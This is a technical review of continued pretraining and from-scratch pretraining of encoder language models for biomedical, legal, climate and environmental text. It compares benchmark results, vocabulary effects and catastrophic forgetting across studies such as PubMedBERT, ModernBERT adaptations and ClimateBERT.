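Continued pretraining on hotel reviews raised accuracy for all three encoders by an average of 0.4 points, or about ten test cases, but none of the gains was statistically significant. Pretraining on book reviews lowered accuracy for all three, even though book reviews are also full of opinions. QARiB's 1.7-point drop was the only statistically significant change in the table.

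TAPT also lowered accuracy for all three encoders, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is within the noise of three runs. Gururangan and colleagues had found gains on every English task. Macro-F1, which gives the rare neutral class the same weight as the others, changed much more. TAPT cut it by 8 points for CAMeLBERT-MSA and raised it by 4 for QARiB. On a second task, finding the words that name the thing reviewed, TAPT raised F1 by 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is also too little to be significant.

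Continued pretraining also helps newer encoders. Touchent and de la Clergerie continued MLM training on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text and tested the resulting models on long and short documents. The English ModernBERT's average score rose from 74.9 to 77.3 over 11 tasks, and its French counterpart's rose from 56.7 to 58.9 over 8 tasks. Training on five times as much English text added only another 0.4 points.

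They also trained the encoder to predict each next word from the words before it, as a generative model does, and then returned to MLM for a tenth as long. This raised the English average to 77.8 and the French to 61.6 with the same amount of text. One likely reason is that next-word prediction gives a training signal at every position, while MLM gives one only at the hidden words. The benefit came from changes in the lower layers. When they froze the lowest eight of the French model's 22 layers during the next-word phase, the advantage over plain MLM disappeared.

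Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the larger French advantage to the French model's original pretraining, which included no biomedical sources. This explanation is plausible for the new method, but plain MLM training produced similar gains in both languages, 2.2 points in French and 2.4 in English, so by that measure the lack of biomedical pretraining made no difference.

### Choosing the text

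Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025), in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations*, continued BERT's pretraining separately on each of seven text collections, including film reviews, tweets, online comments, news and medical abstracts, and tested every version on nine tasks. To isolate the effect of the further pretraining, they trained a simple classifier on each encoder's fixed vectors, with 100 to 1,000 labelled examples, instead of fine-tuning the encoder.

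The vectors improved most when the collection matched the task. With a mismatched collection they sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. To predict which would happen, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni counted the distinct words and short word sequences in the target text and computed the share that also appear in the collection:

coverage = |N_t ∩ N_c| / |N_t|

Coverage is the fraction of distinct sequences in the target text that also occur in the collection. If energy posts contained 50,000 distinct sequences, such as "spent fuel" and "carbon tax", and 30,000 of them occurred in the collection, coverage would be 0.6. Across all pairs of collection and task, the rank correlation between coverage and the improvement was 0.74.

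Coverage can be computed before any training, unlike the fall in MLM loss. It also differs from the vocabulary overlap described earlier because it includes sequences of words and depends on direction, so a large collection can cover a small task well while the task covers little of the collection. However, the collections ranged from 56,000 to 100 million words, and larger ones contain more sequences of every kind, so part of the correlation may reflect size. Fine-tuning may also reduce some of the differences, since it changes the vectors that the test held fixed.

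### What an adapted encoder forgets

Continued pretraining adjusts the same weights that hold what the encoder learned from general text, and the MLM loss on domain text doesn't reward keeping that knowledge. Researchers call the resulting loss of knowledge catastrophic forgetting. Gururangan and colleagues measured it on a sample resembling RoBERTa's original pretraining text. The MLM loss on this sample rose from 1.19 to 1.33 after further pretraining on news, 1.63 after biomedical papers, 1.82 after computer science papers or 2.07 after Amazon reviews. For reviews, this means the typical probability the model assigned to the correct hidden word fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

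Continued pretraining on domain text can also lower accuracy on general tasks. Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, trained RoBERTa for one pass over 4 billion tokens of biomedical articles, then fine-tuned it on general and biomedical tasks. Its average on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of general language tests, fell from 87.6 to 83.0. Over seven general tasks the average fell by 3.9 points, while the average over three biomedical tasks rose by 1.1. They chose the five GLUE tasks because an earlier biomedical version of BERT did badly on them, so the GLUE drop probably overstates the typical loss. Of the five, that earlier model did worst at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, scoring 37.8 against BERT's 57.8.

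Peña and Herbold measured how continued pretraining affected six encoders on both domain and general-language tasks. They continued each encoder's pretraining on 3.3 billion tokens of software-engineering text, then fine-tuned it on 20 software tasks and on the seven tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

| Encoder | Software tasks, before | After | General tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
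| BERT base | 71.6 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 55.1 |
| BERT large | 62.6 | 69.6 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| RoBERTa base | 71.1 | 72.9 | 64.8 | 60.2 |
| RoBERTa large | 57.4 | 66.8 | 65.2 | 63.3 |
| ModernBERT base | 70.9 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 54.8 |
| ModernBERT large | 72.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 | 62.3 |

On average, the encoders gained 3.1 points on software tasks and lost 3.1 on general tasks. The two largest gains, from the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, are doubtful because both models started far below their smaller versions, which suggests a fine-tuning problem more than a lack of software knowledge. Without those two models, the average gain on software tasks was 0.6 points and the average loss on general tasks was 4.2.

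The three base models did better with longer training, gaining 2.4 points on software tasks and losing 1.7 on general ones after 9 to 12 billion tokens. The smaller loss is surprising because forgetting should grow with more domain text. The learning rate may explain it, since it was still high when Peña and Herbold saved the copies trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They also ran each experiment only once, so they can't separate such effects from chance. They suggest that the gains are small because the web text used to pretrain recent models already contains a lot of material from GitHub and Stack Overflow.

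Several methods reduce forgetting. The simplest, called replay, mixes some general text into the domain text. Another lowers the learning rate for the layers nearest the input. A third, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = L_domain + λ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value before the domain training, and F_i estimates how much the weight matters for general text, based on a sample of that text. Weights that matter little can move freely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Arumae and colleagues compared the methods with RoBERTa and with the model trained on biomedical articles alone.

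| Training | General tasks | Biomedical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no further pretraining | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Biomedical text only | 84.4 | 75.7 |
| With replay of general text | 86.0 | 77.2 |
| With lower learning rates near the input | 87.7 | 74.4 |
| With elastic weight consolidation | 87.9 | 77.3 |

Elastic weight consolidation and replay both raised the general and biomedical averages compared with continued pretraining on biomedical text alone. Elastic weight consolidation kept almost all of the general accuracy and did about as well as replay on the biomedical tasks. A second version of replay, which picked its general text by clustering, had the highest biomedical average, 77.7, but kept less of the general accuracy, at 85.7. The biomedical averages cover only three tasks, so small differences between these methods mean little.

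Forgetting matters even if the encoder is used only in the target domain, because texts there also contain ordinary language. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that determine which other words to draw on. Ke and colleagues estimated which of RoBERTa's heads matter most for general language and let those heads change less during DAPT. That alone raised the average over their six tasks from 76.4 to 77.1. They also added a second training objective, which pushed the model's full vectors away from vectors based mainly on the protected heads. With both changes, the average rose to 78.7, and the model scored higher than ordinary DAPT on every task.

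## Biomedical and legal encoders: continuing from a general model or starting from scratch

Continued pretraining updates an encoder's weights but normally keeps its tokenizer, so an encoder for medical papers may still split their text into tokens using a vocabulary built from Wikipedia. A developer can instead pretrain a new encoder from random weights on domain text alone, which allows a vocabulary made for the domain. However, the new encoder starts without anything a general one has learned. Biomedical researchers disagreed about the two methods between 2019 and 2021. The comparison has changed since then because ModernBERT, a general encoder, was pretrained on far more text than any biomedical or legal collection tried so far contains.

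### Domain vocabularies

A program builds a tokenizer's vocabulary by counting pieces of words in a sample of text. In the simplest version, it starts with single characters, joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, adds the result to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A long word becomes a single piece only if it is frequent in the sample. The word "acetyltransferase", for an enzyme that moves acetyl groups between molecules, is much more common in medical abstracts than in Wikipedia or novels.

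Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, compared how the tokenizers of BERT, SciBERT and their own PubMedBERT handle terms like this. SciBERT was pretrained on scientific papers, and PubMedBERT on abstracts from PubMed, a large index of biomedical research.

| Term | BERT | SciBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
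| acetyltransferase | ace-ty-lt-ran-sf-eras-e | acetyl-transferase | whole |
| naloxone (a drug) | na-lo-xon-e | nal-oxo-ne | whole |
| lymphoma | l-ym-ph-oma | whole | whole |
| hypertension | hyper-tension | whole | whole |
| insulin | whole | whole | whole |

BERT splits "acetyltransferase" into seven fragments unrelated to enzymes, so the encoder has to learn what the whole sequence means from context. SciBERT splits it into "acetyl", the chemical group, and "transferase", the kind of enzyme that moves it. *SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) reports that only 42% of the model's 30,000-piece vocabulary also appears in BERT's.

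Splitting words into more fragments makes inputs longer. On the 13 biomedical datasets that Gu and colleagues used, BERT's vocabulary produced sequences 17% to 40% longer than PubMedBERT's. Descriptions of drug interactions averaged 106 pieces with BERT's vocabulary and 76 with PubMedBERT's. Length matters most when a text exceeds 512 pieces, the limit for BERT-type encoders. In BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions to be answered from a passage, inputs average 702 pieces with BERT's vocabulary and 541 with PubMedBERT's. The encoder could therefore process 73% of an average-length input in the first case and 95% in the second.

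It seems to matter less whether the tokenizer splits words into pieces that make sense to a person. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) describes a tokenizer that splits medical terms more like human judges do. BioVocabBERT, an encoder pretrained with it, scored almost the same as a replica of PubMedBERT on finding medical names and linking them to database entries. This weakens the argument that an encoder needs meaningful word pieces, but it doesn't test BERT's own vocabulary, because both vocabularies came from biomedical text.

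### BioBERT, SciBERT and PubMedBERT

*BioBERT*, released in January 2019, started from BERT's weights, kept its vocabulary, and continued pretraining on PubMed abstracts and full articles for 23 days on eight graphics processors.

Beltagy and colleagues released SciBERT two months later. They trained it from random weights, with the new vocabulary, on 1.14 million papers, 82% of them biomedical and the rest from computer science. Training took a week on one eight-core TPU. After fine-tuning, SciBERT's average score was 2.11 points higher than BERT's. They also continued BERT's pretraining on the same papers with the old vocabulary. This took two days less, and the resulting model's average score was only 0.60 points below SciBERT's. They concluded that most of the gain came from the scientific text. The 0.60-point difference can't be credited to the vocabulary alone, because the two versions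 also had different starting weights.

The seven-point gap between the published SciBERT and BioBERT scores on ChemProt, the chemical–protein task, came mostly from differences in how the two teams prepared or scored the task. SciBERT scored 83.64 and BioBERT 76.68, but plain BERT also beat BioBERT's published score in the SciBERT tests, with 79.14. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the models with one procedure, BioBERT scored 76.14 and SciBERT 75.24.

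Gu and colleagues made the strongest case for starting from scratch, arguing that a field with abundant text gains nothing from general text and that continued pretraining may not fully undo a poor starting point. They trained PubMedBERT on 14 million abstracts (3.2 billion words) for about five days on 16 graphics processors. Their benchmark, BLURB, averages scores within each of six task types and then across the types. BERT scored 76.11, SciBERT 78.86, BioBERT 80.34 and PubMedBERT 81.16. RoBERTa was pretrained on the most text but scored only 76.46.

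A further experiment varied the vocabulary and the starting point separately.

| Pretraining | Vocabulary | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|
| General text, then PubMed (BioBERT) | BERT's | 80.34 |
| General text, then PubMed | PubMed | 80.03 |
| PubMed only, half the computation | PubMed | 80.23 |
| PubMed only (PubMedBERT) | PubMed | 81.16 |

The new vocabulary didn't help an encoder that was first pretrained on general text. An encoder pretrained only on PubMed text scored about the same as BioBERT with half the computation, and higher with the same computation. On this evidence, pretraining on Wikipedia and books first didn't help.

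The advantage is small, however, and more than half of it comes from a test set of 20 sentence pairs. That dataset is the only one for sentence similarity, which is one of BLURB's six equally weighted task types. PubMedBERT scored 92.30 on it and BioBERT 89.52, which accounts for 0.46 of PubMedBERT's overall lead of 0.82. PubMedBERT scored higher than BioBERT on 11 of the 13 datasets, so it probably was the better encoder, but by less than a point on most of them.

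The same caution applies to the vocabulary. Gu and colleagues also continued BERT's pretraining with its old vocabulary, hiding whole words at a time as they had for PubMedBERT. (If only "oma" is hidden in "l-ym-ph-oma", the remaining pieces make it easy to guess.) This encoder scored 79.96, 1.20 points below PubMedBERT. About 0.9 points of that gap come from BioASQ, where it scored 76.41 and PubMedBERT scored 87.56 on only 140 test questions. Truncation could have contributed, since more of each BioASQ passage exceeds the length limit with BERT's vocabulary. But BioBERT has the same vocabulary and scored 84.14, so chance probably played a large part too.

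Separating the two effects fully also requires an encoder trained from scratch with a general vocabulary. In *The Word and the Way*, He, Frei and Schmitt (2026) included one in ChristBERT, a family of German medical encoders. They used 13.5 gigabytes of text, about two-fifths of it English hospital notes machine-translated into German. One encoder continued from a general German model, another started from scratch with the general vocabulary, and a third started from scratch with a medical one. Across five tasks, starting from scratch worked well for highly specialised clinical text, while continuing suited medical text written in more ordinary language. This fits the vocabulary argument, since clinical notes contain many abbreviations and terms that general text lacks.

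### ModernBERT and US court opinions

Early results from pretraining on legal text were disappointing, although law had seemed a good candidate for it. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that the existing legal tests were too easy. They built CaseHOLD, a set of more than 53,000 multiple-choice questions in which a model picks the holding of a cited case (the legal point the court decided). Across three legal tasks, the gain from legal pretraining was larger on more specialised tasks. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal tests, gave a similar result. Its two legal encoders had their clearest advantage on the two datasets drawn from US case law.

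Stammbach and Henderson repeated the comparison with ModernBERT, using 8.3 million US court opinions (about 13 billion words). For both the base and large sizes, they continued ModernBERT's pretraining on the opinions and also trained a new encoder from scratch with a legal vocabulary. Each run took 60 to 72 hours on a single GPU.

They tested the encoders on four tasks. In SCOTUS, the model sorts Supreme Court opinions into 14 issue areas. CaseHOLD is the multiple-choice test above. LePaRD and BarExam QA are retrieval tasks, scored by how often the correct passage is among the first ten results. In LePaRD, the model looks for the passage that a court goes on to cite. In BarExam QA, it looks for the paragraph that bears on an invented case from a bar exam.

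| Task | Size | ModernBERT | From scratch | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS | base | 65.3 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| SCOTUS | large | 68.6 | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| CaseHOLD | base | 74.8 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| CaseHOLD | large | 76.9 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| LePaRD | base | 70.6 | 72.2 | 71.5 |
| LePaRD | large | 73.9 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| BarExam QA | base | 2.6 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| BarExam QA | large | 5.7 | 10.5 | 11.8 |

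Continued pretraining improved every score. The gains on the classification tasks were statistically significant in three of four cases, all but the large model on SCOTUS. The continued base model also beat the best earlier legal encoders of its size, which had scored 65.9 on SCOTUS and 75.4 on CaseHOLD.

Stammbach and Henderson label these SCOTUS scores micro-F1, but the 65.9 they list for an earlier legal encoder is the macro-F1 in *LexGLUE*, so the two column headings seem to be swapped. The large and base from-scratch models also have identical scores, down to the error margins, which is probably a copying mistake. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the large from-scratch model also lost to plain ModernBERT on CaseHOLD.

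Starting from scratch therefore did worse on classification than continuing from a general model, the reverse of what Gu and colleagues had found. Stammbach and Henderson suggest that ModernBERT's two trillion tokens of general pretraining outweigh the benefit of a fresh start. The amounts of training text support this explanation. BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words and PubMedBERT on 3.2 billion, so starting from scratch did not mean training on much less text. ModernBERT had trained on roughly 150 times as much text as the legal collection contains. Stammbach and Henderson do not rule out that a much larger legal collection would change the result.

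ModernBERT's vocabulary also suits law well. The legal tokenizer shortens Supreme Court opinions by only about 2%, far less than the reduction on medical text. Legal writing consists mostly of ordinary words with special meanings, so a new vocabulary helps little.

The exception is retrieval, where the from-scratch encoder was the best base model on both tasks. When Stammbach and Henderson compared vectors without fine-tuning, it was also best on LePaRD in both sizes. The base version placed the correct passage in the first ten results for 11.1% of queries, compared with 8.9% for the continued model and 6.9% for plain ModernBERT. They suggest that exact legal wording matters more for retrieval than for classification. Testing this would require a from-scratch encoder with ModernBERT's vocabulary, as in the German study.

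Continued pretraining on US court opinions also made the encoders lose some knowledge of other legal systems. Stammbach and Henderson hid legal terms in sentences and checked whether the model's first guess was right. The large model's accuracy rose from 53% to 62% on US legal terms and from 16% to 40% on the names of contract sections. It fell from 52% to 47% on terms from the European Court of Human Rights and from 38% to 33% on terms from the EU's Court of Justice. The base model lost only one or two points on the European terms.

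### Biomedical versions of ModernBERT

Two teams adapted ModernBERT to medicine in 2025 by continuing its pretraining. For *BioClinical ModernBERT*, Sounack, Davis and colleagues (2025) first made three passes over 53.5 billion tokens, mostly PubMed abstracts and articles but including 2.8 billion tokens from 20 collections of clinical text. They then made three more passes over the clinical text alone. They included clinical text in the first phase to reduce forgetting in the second. Accuracy on ChemProt, which comes from research abstracts, changed by only 0.3 points between the phases, falling for the base model and rising for the large one.

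In *Clinical ModernBERT*, Lee, Wu and Chiang (2025) used less text, 13 billion tokens of abstracts, hospital notes and medical codes with their descriptions. They added clinical tokens to ModernBERT's vocabulary, masked medical terms more often than other words, and trained on sequences of 128 tokens. In their own tests, the model outperformed BioBERT and plain ModernBERT at classifying patient records and retrieving similar patients. It scored 0.766 at finding medical names, compared with 0.794 for BioBERT and 0.517 for ModernBERT.

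Sounack and colleagues tested both models together with older encoders.

| Encoder | Longest input | ChemProt | Phenotype | X-ray findings | Social history | Personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 512 | 89.5 | 26.6 | 94.9 | 55.8 | 74.3 |
| Clinical-BigBird | 4,096 | 87.4 | 26.5 | 94.0 | 53.3 | 71.2 |
| ModernBERT | 8,192 | 89.5 | 48.4 | 94.0 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
| Clinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 86.9 | 54.9 | 93.7 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
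| BioClinical ModernBERT | 8,192 | 89.9 | 58.1 | 95.1 | 58.5 | 82.7 |

The phenotype task is to mark which of 14 patient conditions a hospital note records. The tasks in the last three columns are to find specific items in clinical text. "Personal details" are names, dates and other information that hospitals must remove.

BioClinical ModernBERT improved on plain ModernBERT on every task, by 0.4 to 9.7 points. Clinical ModernBERT did worse than plain ModernBERT on three of the five tasks, and by 34 points on personal details. Its short training sequences may be one cause. Sounack and colleagues also found that the published model's settings file describes a BERT architecture, and they attributed its slow speed on long texts to this error. The error could also have lowered its accuracy, so these scores are weak evidence against the training recipe.

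Touchent and de la Clergerie changed the training task instead, with the temporary switch to next-word prediction described earlier. During the switch, they kept the model from using the text to the right of each piece. They tested returns to MLM lasting 2.5% to 50% as long as the next-word phase and chose 10%. Shorter returns scored about a point lower, and longer ones did not improve the score.

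The table gives average scores over 8 French and 11 English biomedical tasks. The encoders in the last two columns were trained on the same text with the same amount of computation.

| Encoder | No adaptation | MLM only | With the next-word phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, base | 56.7 | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, large | – | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, base (50 billion tokens) | 74.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
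| English, large (50 billion tokens) | – | 77.9 | 78.7 |

The base model with the next-word phase did better on all eight French tasks and on 7 of 11 English tasks, but a gain of 0.3 points is too small to justify the extra complication for most users.

The French base model lost its advantage, averaging 59.3, when Touchent and de la Clergerie froze its lowest eight layers during the next-word phase. Freezing seven middle layers instead gave 61.2. Freezing the lowest eight only during the return to MLM also gave 61.2, which means the change in those layers had already happened by then and lasted. But the lower layers alone do not account for the benefit. When the researchers copied them into the MLM-only encoder, its score on one French task fell slightly, and copying any other group of layers recovered no more than 35% of the gap, apparently because the layers had adapted to one another.

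To explain the smaller English gain, Touchent and de la Clergerie also assume that English ModernBERT had already seen biomedical text. ModernBERT's pretraining mixture is not itemised, so they infer this because modern mixtures commonly include PubMed. Stammbach and Henderson inferred the opposite about case law in the same corpus.

### Document length as a confounder

ModernBERT can read more of a document than BERT-type encoders can, and its pretraining also differs. To measure the effect of input length, Stammbach and Henderson fine-tuned each encoder on SCOTUS, where the average opinion is about 8,000 tokens long, once with inputs of 512 tokens and once with inputs of 8,192.

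| Encoder | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, base | 56.8 | 65.3 | +8.5 |
| From scratch, base | 60.4 | 63.4 | +3.0 |
| Continued, base | 61.5 | 67.5 | +6.0 |
| ModernBERT, large | 63.0 | 68.6 | +5.6 |
| Continued, large | 67.0 | 69.3 | +2.3 |

Increasing the input length from 512 to 8,192 tokens added 8.5 points to plain ModernBERT, while legal pretraining added 4.7 points at 512 tokens and 2.2 at 8,192. Legal pretraining may have helped less at the longer length because a long opinion supplies many clues to its subject that an encoder can use without legal pretraining. The base encoder trained from scratch beat plain ModernBERT by 3.6 points at 512 tokens but lost by 1.9 at 8,192. Testing only at 512 tokens would therefore have led to the conclusion that starting from scratch beats using a general model.

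Comparisons between old domain encoders and new general ones can therefore be misleading. In Touchent and de la Clergerie's French tests, the general ModernBERT-type model averaged 56.7 without adaptation. CamemBERT-bio, which continued from a general French encoder, averaged 38.3, and DrBERT, trained from scratch on medical text, averaged 50.1. Both medical encoders read at most 512 tokens. On CANTEMIST, a cancer-coding task with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, CamemBERT-bio scored 12.8 and the general model 63.3. On the two tasks of finding medical names, which have shorter inputs, CamemBERT-bio scored 2.8 and 5.5 points higher than the general model.

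Input length doesn't explain every difference, though. DrBERT and CamemBERT-bio have the same input limit, yet DrBERT scored 37.9 on CANTEMIST, three times CamemBERT-bio's score. On Phenotype, it is also hard to tell whether longer inputs caused the rise from BioBERT's 26.6 to ModernBERT's 48.4, and whether medical text caused the further rise to 58.1. Clinical-BigBird can read 4,096 tokens but scored no better than BioBERT. In Touchent and de la Clergerie's tests, PubMedBERT reached 52.0 with only 512 tokens, more than the unadapted ModernBERT.

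The same model can also score differently in separate tests. BioClinical ModernBERT scored 58.1 on Phenotype and 58.5 on social history in its developers' tests, but 60.7 and 56.0 in Touchent and de la Clergerie's. Test procedure and chance can therefore produce differences of about two points between encoders from separate papers.

### Where PubMedBERT still leads

PubMedBERT dates from 2020, reads only 512 tokens at a time and was trained on 3.2 billion words, but it is still among the best encoders for finding names in biomedical abstracts. Touchent and de la Clergerie included four such tasks. The last two columns show their own English encoders, which they trained with the next-word phase and 50 billion tokens of medical text.

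| Names to find | PubMedBERT | ModernBERT, base | Adapted, base | Adapted, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body (AnatEM) | 83.3 | 77.2 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Chemicals and diseases (BC5CDR) | 89.7 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Genes, proteins and cells (JNLPBA) | 74.9 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 75.3 |
| Diseases (NCBI) | 82.1 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
| Average | 82.5 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 82.5 |

PubMedBERT beat the adapted base model on all four tasks. The large model only matched PubMedBERT, despite having more than three times as many weights. Over all 11 English tasks, the adapted base model averaged 78.0 and PubMedBERT 77.0, but nearly all of that lead comes from the Phenotype task. Without it, the averages are 79.6 and 79.5.

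The vocabulary is one possible reason. These tasks label individual words, and in the word-scrambling experiments described earlier, accuracy fell most on such tasks when the encoder didn't know the words. A tokenizer that keeps "naloxone" whole also gives the encoder one vector to label instead of four. However, BioVocabBERT and PubMedBERT score nearly the same, which suggests that the exact splits matter little once the vocabulary comes from medical text.

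The other likely reason is how closely the pretraining text matches the tasks. PubMedBERT learned only from abstracts, and most of the tests consist of abstracts. When Gu and colleagues added full articles, making the pretraining text five times larger, the BLURB score fell from 81.16 to 81.01, and it rose to 81.50 only with 60% more training. Touchent and de la Clergerie's English text mixed full articles, medical instructions and hospital notes. Training a ModernBERT-type encoder on PubMed abstracts both with and without a PubMed vocabulary would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

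Work on French shows how much the choice of text can matter when everything else stays the same. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, pretrained a series of ModernBERT-type encoders from scratch, each on 20 billion tokens, and varied only the text. They started with medical pages from the web and scored each page by the share of its characters that belong to medical terms:

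density = characters in medical terms / all characters

The idea is that MLM hides pieces at random, so on a page with few medical terms the encoder mostly practises predicting ordinary words. Huang and colleagues rescaled the results on seven tasks from 0 for the weakest encoder to 100 for the strongest. Unfiltered medical pages scored 45.0, about the same as an existing hand-collected medical corpus (45.6). Keeping only pages with a density of at least 0.1 raised the score to 78.3, and also requiring high educational quality raised it to 81.3. Rescaling stretches small differences, so these scores rank the texts but don't show how many points of F1 a better selection adds.

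## Climate, environmental and political text

Medical abstracts are full of words that are rare in general text, while climate and political texts share much more of their vocabulary with the news, which made up almost half of RoBERTa's pretraining text. Researchers have built encoders for climate and political text, usually by continuing the pretraining of a general model. On climate text, the typical gain has been under one point. One political encoder gained more, but only after its developers changed the pretraining task, and it gained nothing on tweets.

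### ClimateBERT and its pretraining text

ClimateBERT appeared in 2021 and was the first encoder pretrained on a large climate collection. In *CLIMATEBERT*, Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2022) continued pretraining DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, on 2,046,523 paragraphs. Half came from news articles, and the rest came in roughly equal parts from research abstracts and the climate and sustainability reports of more than 600 companies. They left out full research articles as too specialised and tweets as too noisy. Training took 48 hours on two graphics cards.

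Webersinke and colleagues found a 57.05% overlap between the vocabulary of this collection and that of RoBERTa's pretraining text. They took this as a sign that the two differ, and expected considerable gains. But Gururangan and colleagues, whose method they followed, had found overlaps below 30% for biomedical and computer science papers. By that standard, climate text is fairly close to general text, so the gain should be small. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different samples to represent RoBERTa's text.

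Webersinke and colleagues also added 235 common words from the climate collection to the tokenizer, which raised its vocabulary from 50,265 to 50,500 pieces. The list includes "CO2", "methane" and "biomass", but also "however", "several" and "increase", which are common in any text. They report that the extra tokens improved results overall but give no figures.

The MLM loss on held-out climate paragraphs fell by 48%, from 2.238 to 1.157, so the typical probability that the model gave to the correct hidden word rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Gururangan and colleagues measured a fall of 25% for RoBERTa on biomedical papers. The difference may partly reflect the starting model, because a compressed model probably predicts any text less well to begin with. It may also reflect the test, because Webersinke and colleagues assigned individual paragraphs to training or testing at random, and a test paragraph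 could come from the same company report as several training paragraphs.

### What the lower loss was worth

Webersinke and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on three tasks. They ran each experiment 60 times, each time training on a different random 90% of the examples and testing on the remaining 10%. The table gives the average F1 ± the standard deviation across runs.

| Task | Examples | DistilRoBERTa | ClimateBERT, all paragraphs | Best ClimateBERT variant |
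|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a company paragraph about climate? | 1,220 | 0.986 ± 0.010 | 0.989 ± 0.010 | 0.991 ± 0.008 |
| Does it describe a risk, an opportunity or neither? | 1,000 | 0.825 ± 0.046 | 0.838 ± 0.036 | 0.838 ± 0.036 |
| Does the evidence support or refute a claim? | 2,745 | 0.748 ± 0.036 | 0.755 ± 0.037 | 0.757 ± 0.044 |

The paper's summary reports error reductions of up to 35.71%. That figure comes from the first row and divides the gain by the errors that DistilRoBERTa still made:

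(0.991 − 0.986) / (1 − 0.986) = 0.005 / 0.014 = 35.71%

Each run tested about 122 paragraphs, so a gain of 0.005 equals roughly 0.6 of a paragraph. Rounding alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 41%. The score of 0.991 comes from a variant trained only on the 70% of paragraphs most similar to this task's texts. The variant trained on the whole collection scored 0.989, which gives a reduction of 21% by the same formula.

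The gain of 0.013 on the second task is about a third of the standard deviation. Averages over 60 runs vary less than single runs, but all 60 runs use the same 1,000 paragraphs, so the gain might not hold on new ones.

Webersinke and colleagues call the second task sentiment analysis, but its labels do not record tone. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language tools for finding companies' misleading climate claims, gives the example of a firm that says its risk management has prepared it for extreme weather. A sentiment model labels the sentence positive, while a model trained on the risk labels marks it as a risk. A classifier that had learned tone from restaurant reviews could also wrongly label it positive, however well its encoder knew climate vocabulary.

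### Fifteen later comparisons

Calamai and colleagues collected 15 published comparisons between ClimateBERT and DistilRoBERTa, eight of which are in the table. About half of the 15 come from ClimaBench, a set of seven climate tasks that Spokoyny, Laud and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Answering Climate Questionnaires from Unstructured Climate Reports*. The word-based baselines classify text using only the frequency of words or short phrases.

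| Task | Text | Word-based | DistilRoBERTa | ClimateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a sentence to a climate disclosure recommendation (TCFD) | Company reports | 86.7 | 81.9 | 85.2 |
| Find which survey question an answer responds to (ClimaINS) | Insurers' answers | 86.0 | 84.4 | 84.8 |
| Is a sentence about climate? (ClimaText) | Wikipedia, company filings | 83.4 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| Net-zero target, reduction target or neither? | Statements of targets | – | 94.4 | 96.2 |
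| Sort answers into 12 topics | Cities' answers | 58.3 | 63.6 | 64.2 |
| Sort articles into 20 topics | Science news | 48.0 | 51.1 | 53.0 |
| Sort posts into 5 topics (ClimateEng) | Tweets | 51.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 |
| For or against preventing climate change? (ClimateStance) | Tweets | 42.9 | 52.5 | 52.8 |

Scores are F1 except for TCFD, which uses the area under the ROC curve (random guessing scores 50). Excluding TCFD and one row that only averages other rows, ClimateBERT scored higher in ten of 13 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.9 points and a median gain of 0.5. The largest gain, 4.8 points, was on judging climate claims against evidence. Webersinke and colleagues had found a gain of 0.9 points on claims from the same source.

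The exact ClimateStance scores are 52.84 and 52.51, on a test set of only about 300 tweets. Always choosing the most common label gives a macro-F1 of 29.68, which implies that this label covers about 80% of the tweets. The other two labels determine two-thirds of the score but cover only about 60 tweets, so the 0.33 gap is too small to be meaningful.

Full-size RoBERTa scored 59.69 on the same tweets, and averaged 71.14 over all of ClimaBench, against 69.44 for ClimateBERT and 69.27 for DistilRoBERTa. RoBERTa and ClimateBERT differ in both size and pretraining, so this comparison doesn't show that pretraining on climate text was useless. But a developer who has the compute to run RoBERTa would probably get better results with it than with ClimateBERT.

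EnvironmentalBERT is a family of encoders made by further pretraining RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa on text about companies' environmental, social and governance records. Each encoder can therefore be compared with the model it started from, which is the same size. The developers tested the encoders on recognising sentences about each of the three themes.

| Theme | RoBERTa | With further pretraining | DistilRoBERTa | With further pretraining |
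|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 92.35 | 93.19 | 90.97 | 92.35 |
| Social | 89.87 | 91.90 | 90.59 | 91.24 |
| Governance | 77.03 | 78.48 | 76.65 | 78.86 |

All six scores rose with further pretraining, by 1.4 points on average. The standard deviations range from 1.0 to 2.6 points, but a small real gain is likely because every score rose. However, on a separate task of recognising paragraphs about water, the further-pretrained DistilRoBERTa scored slightly lower than the ordinary one, 94.47 against 94.98.

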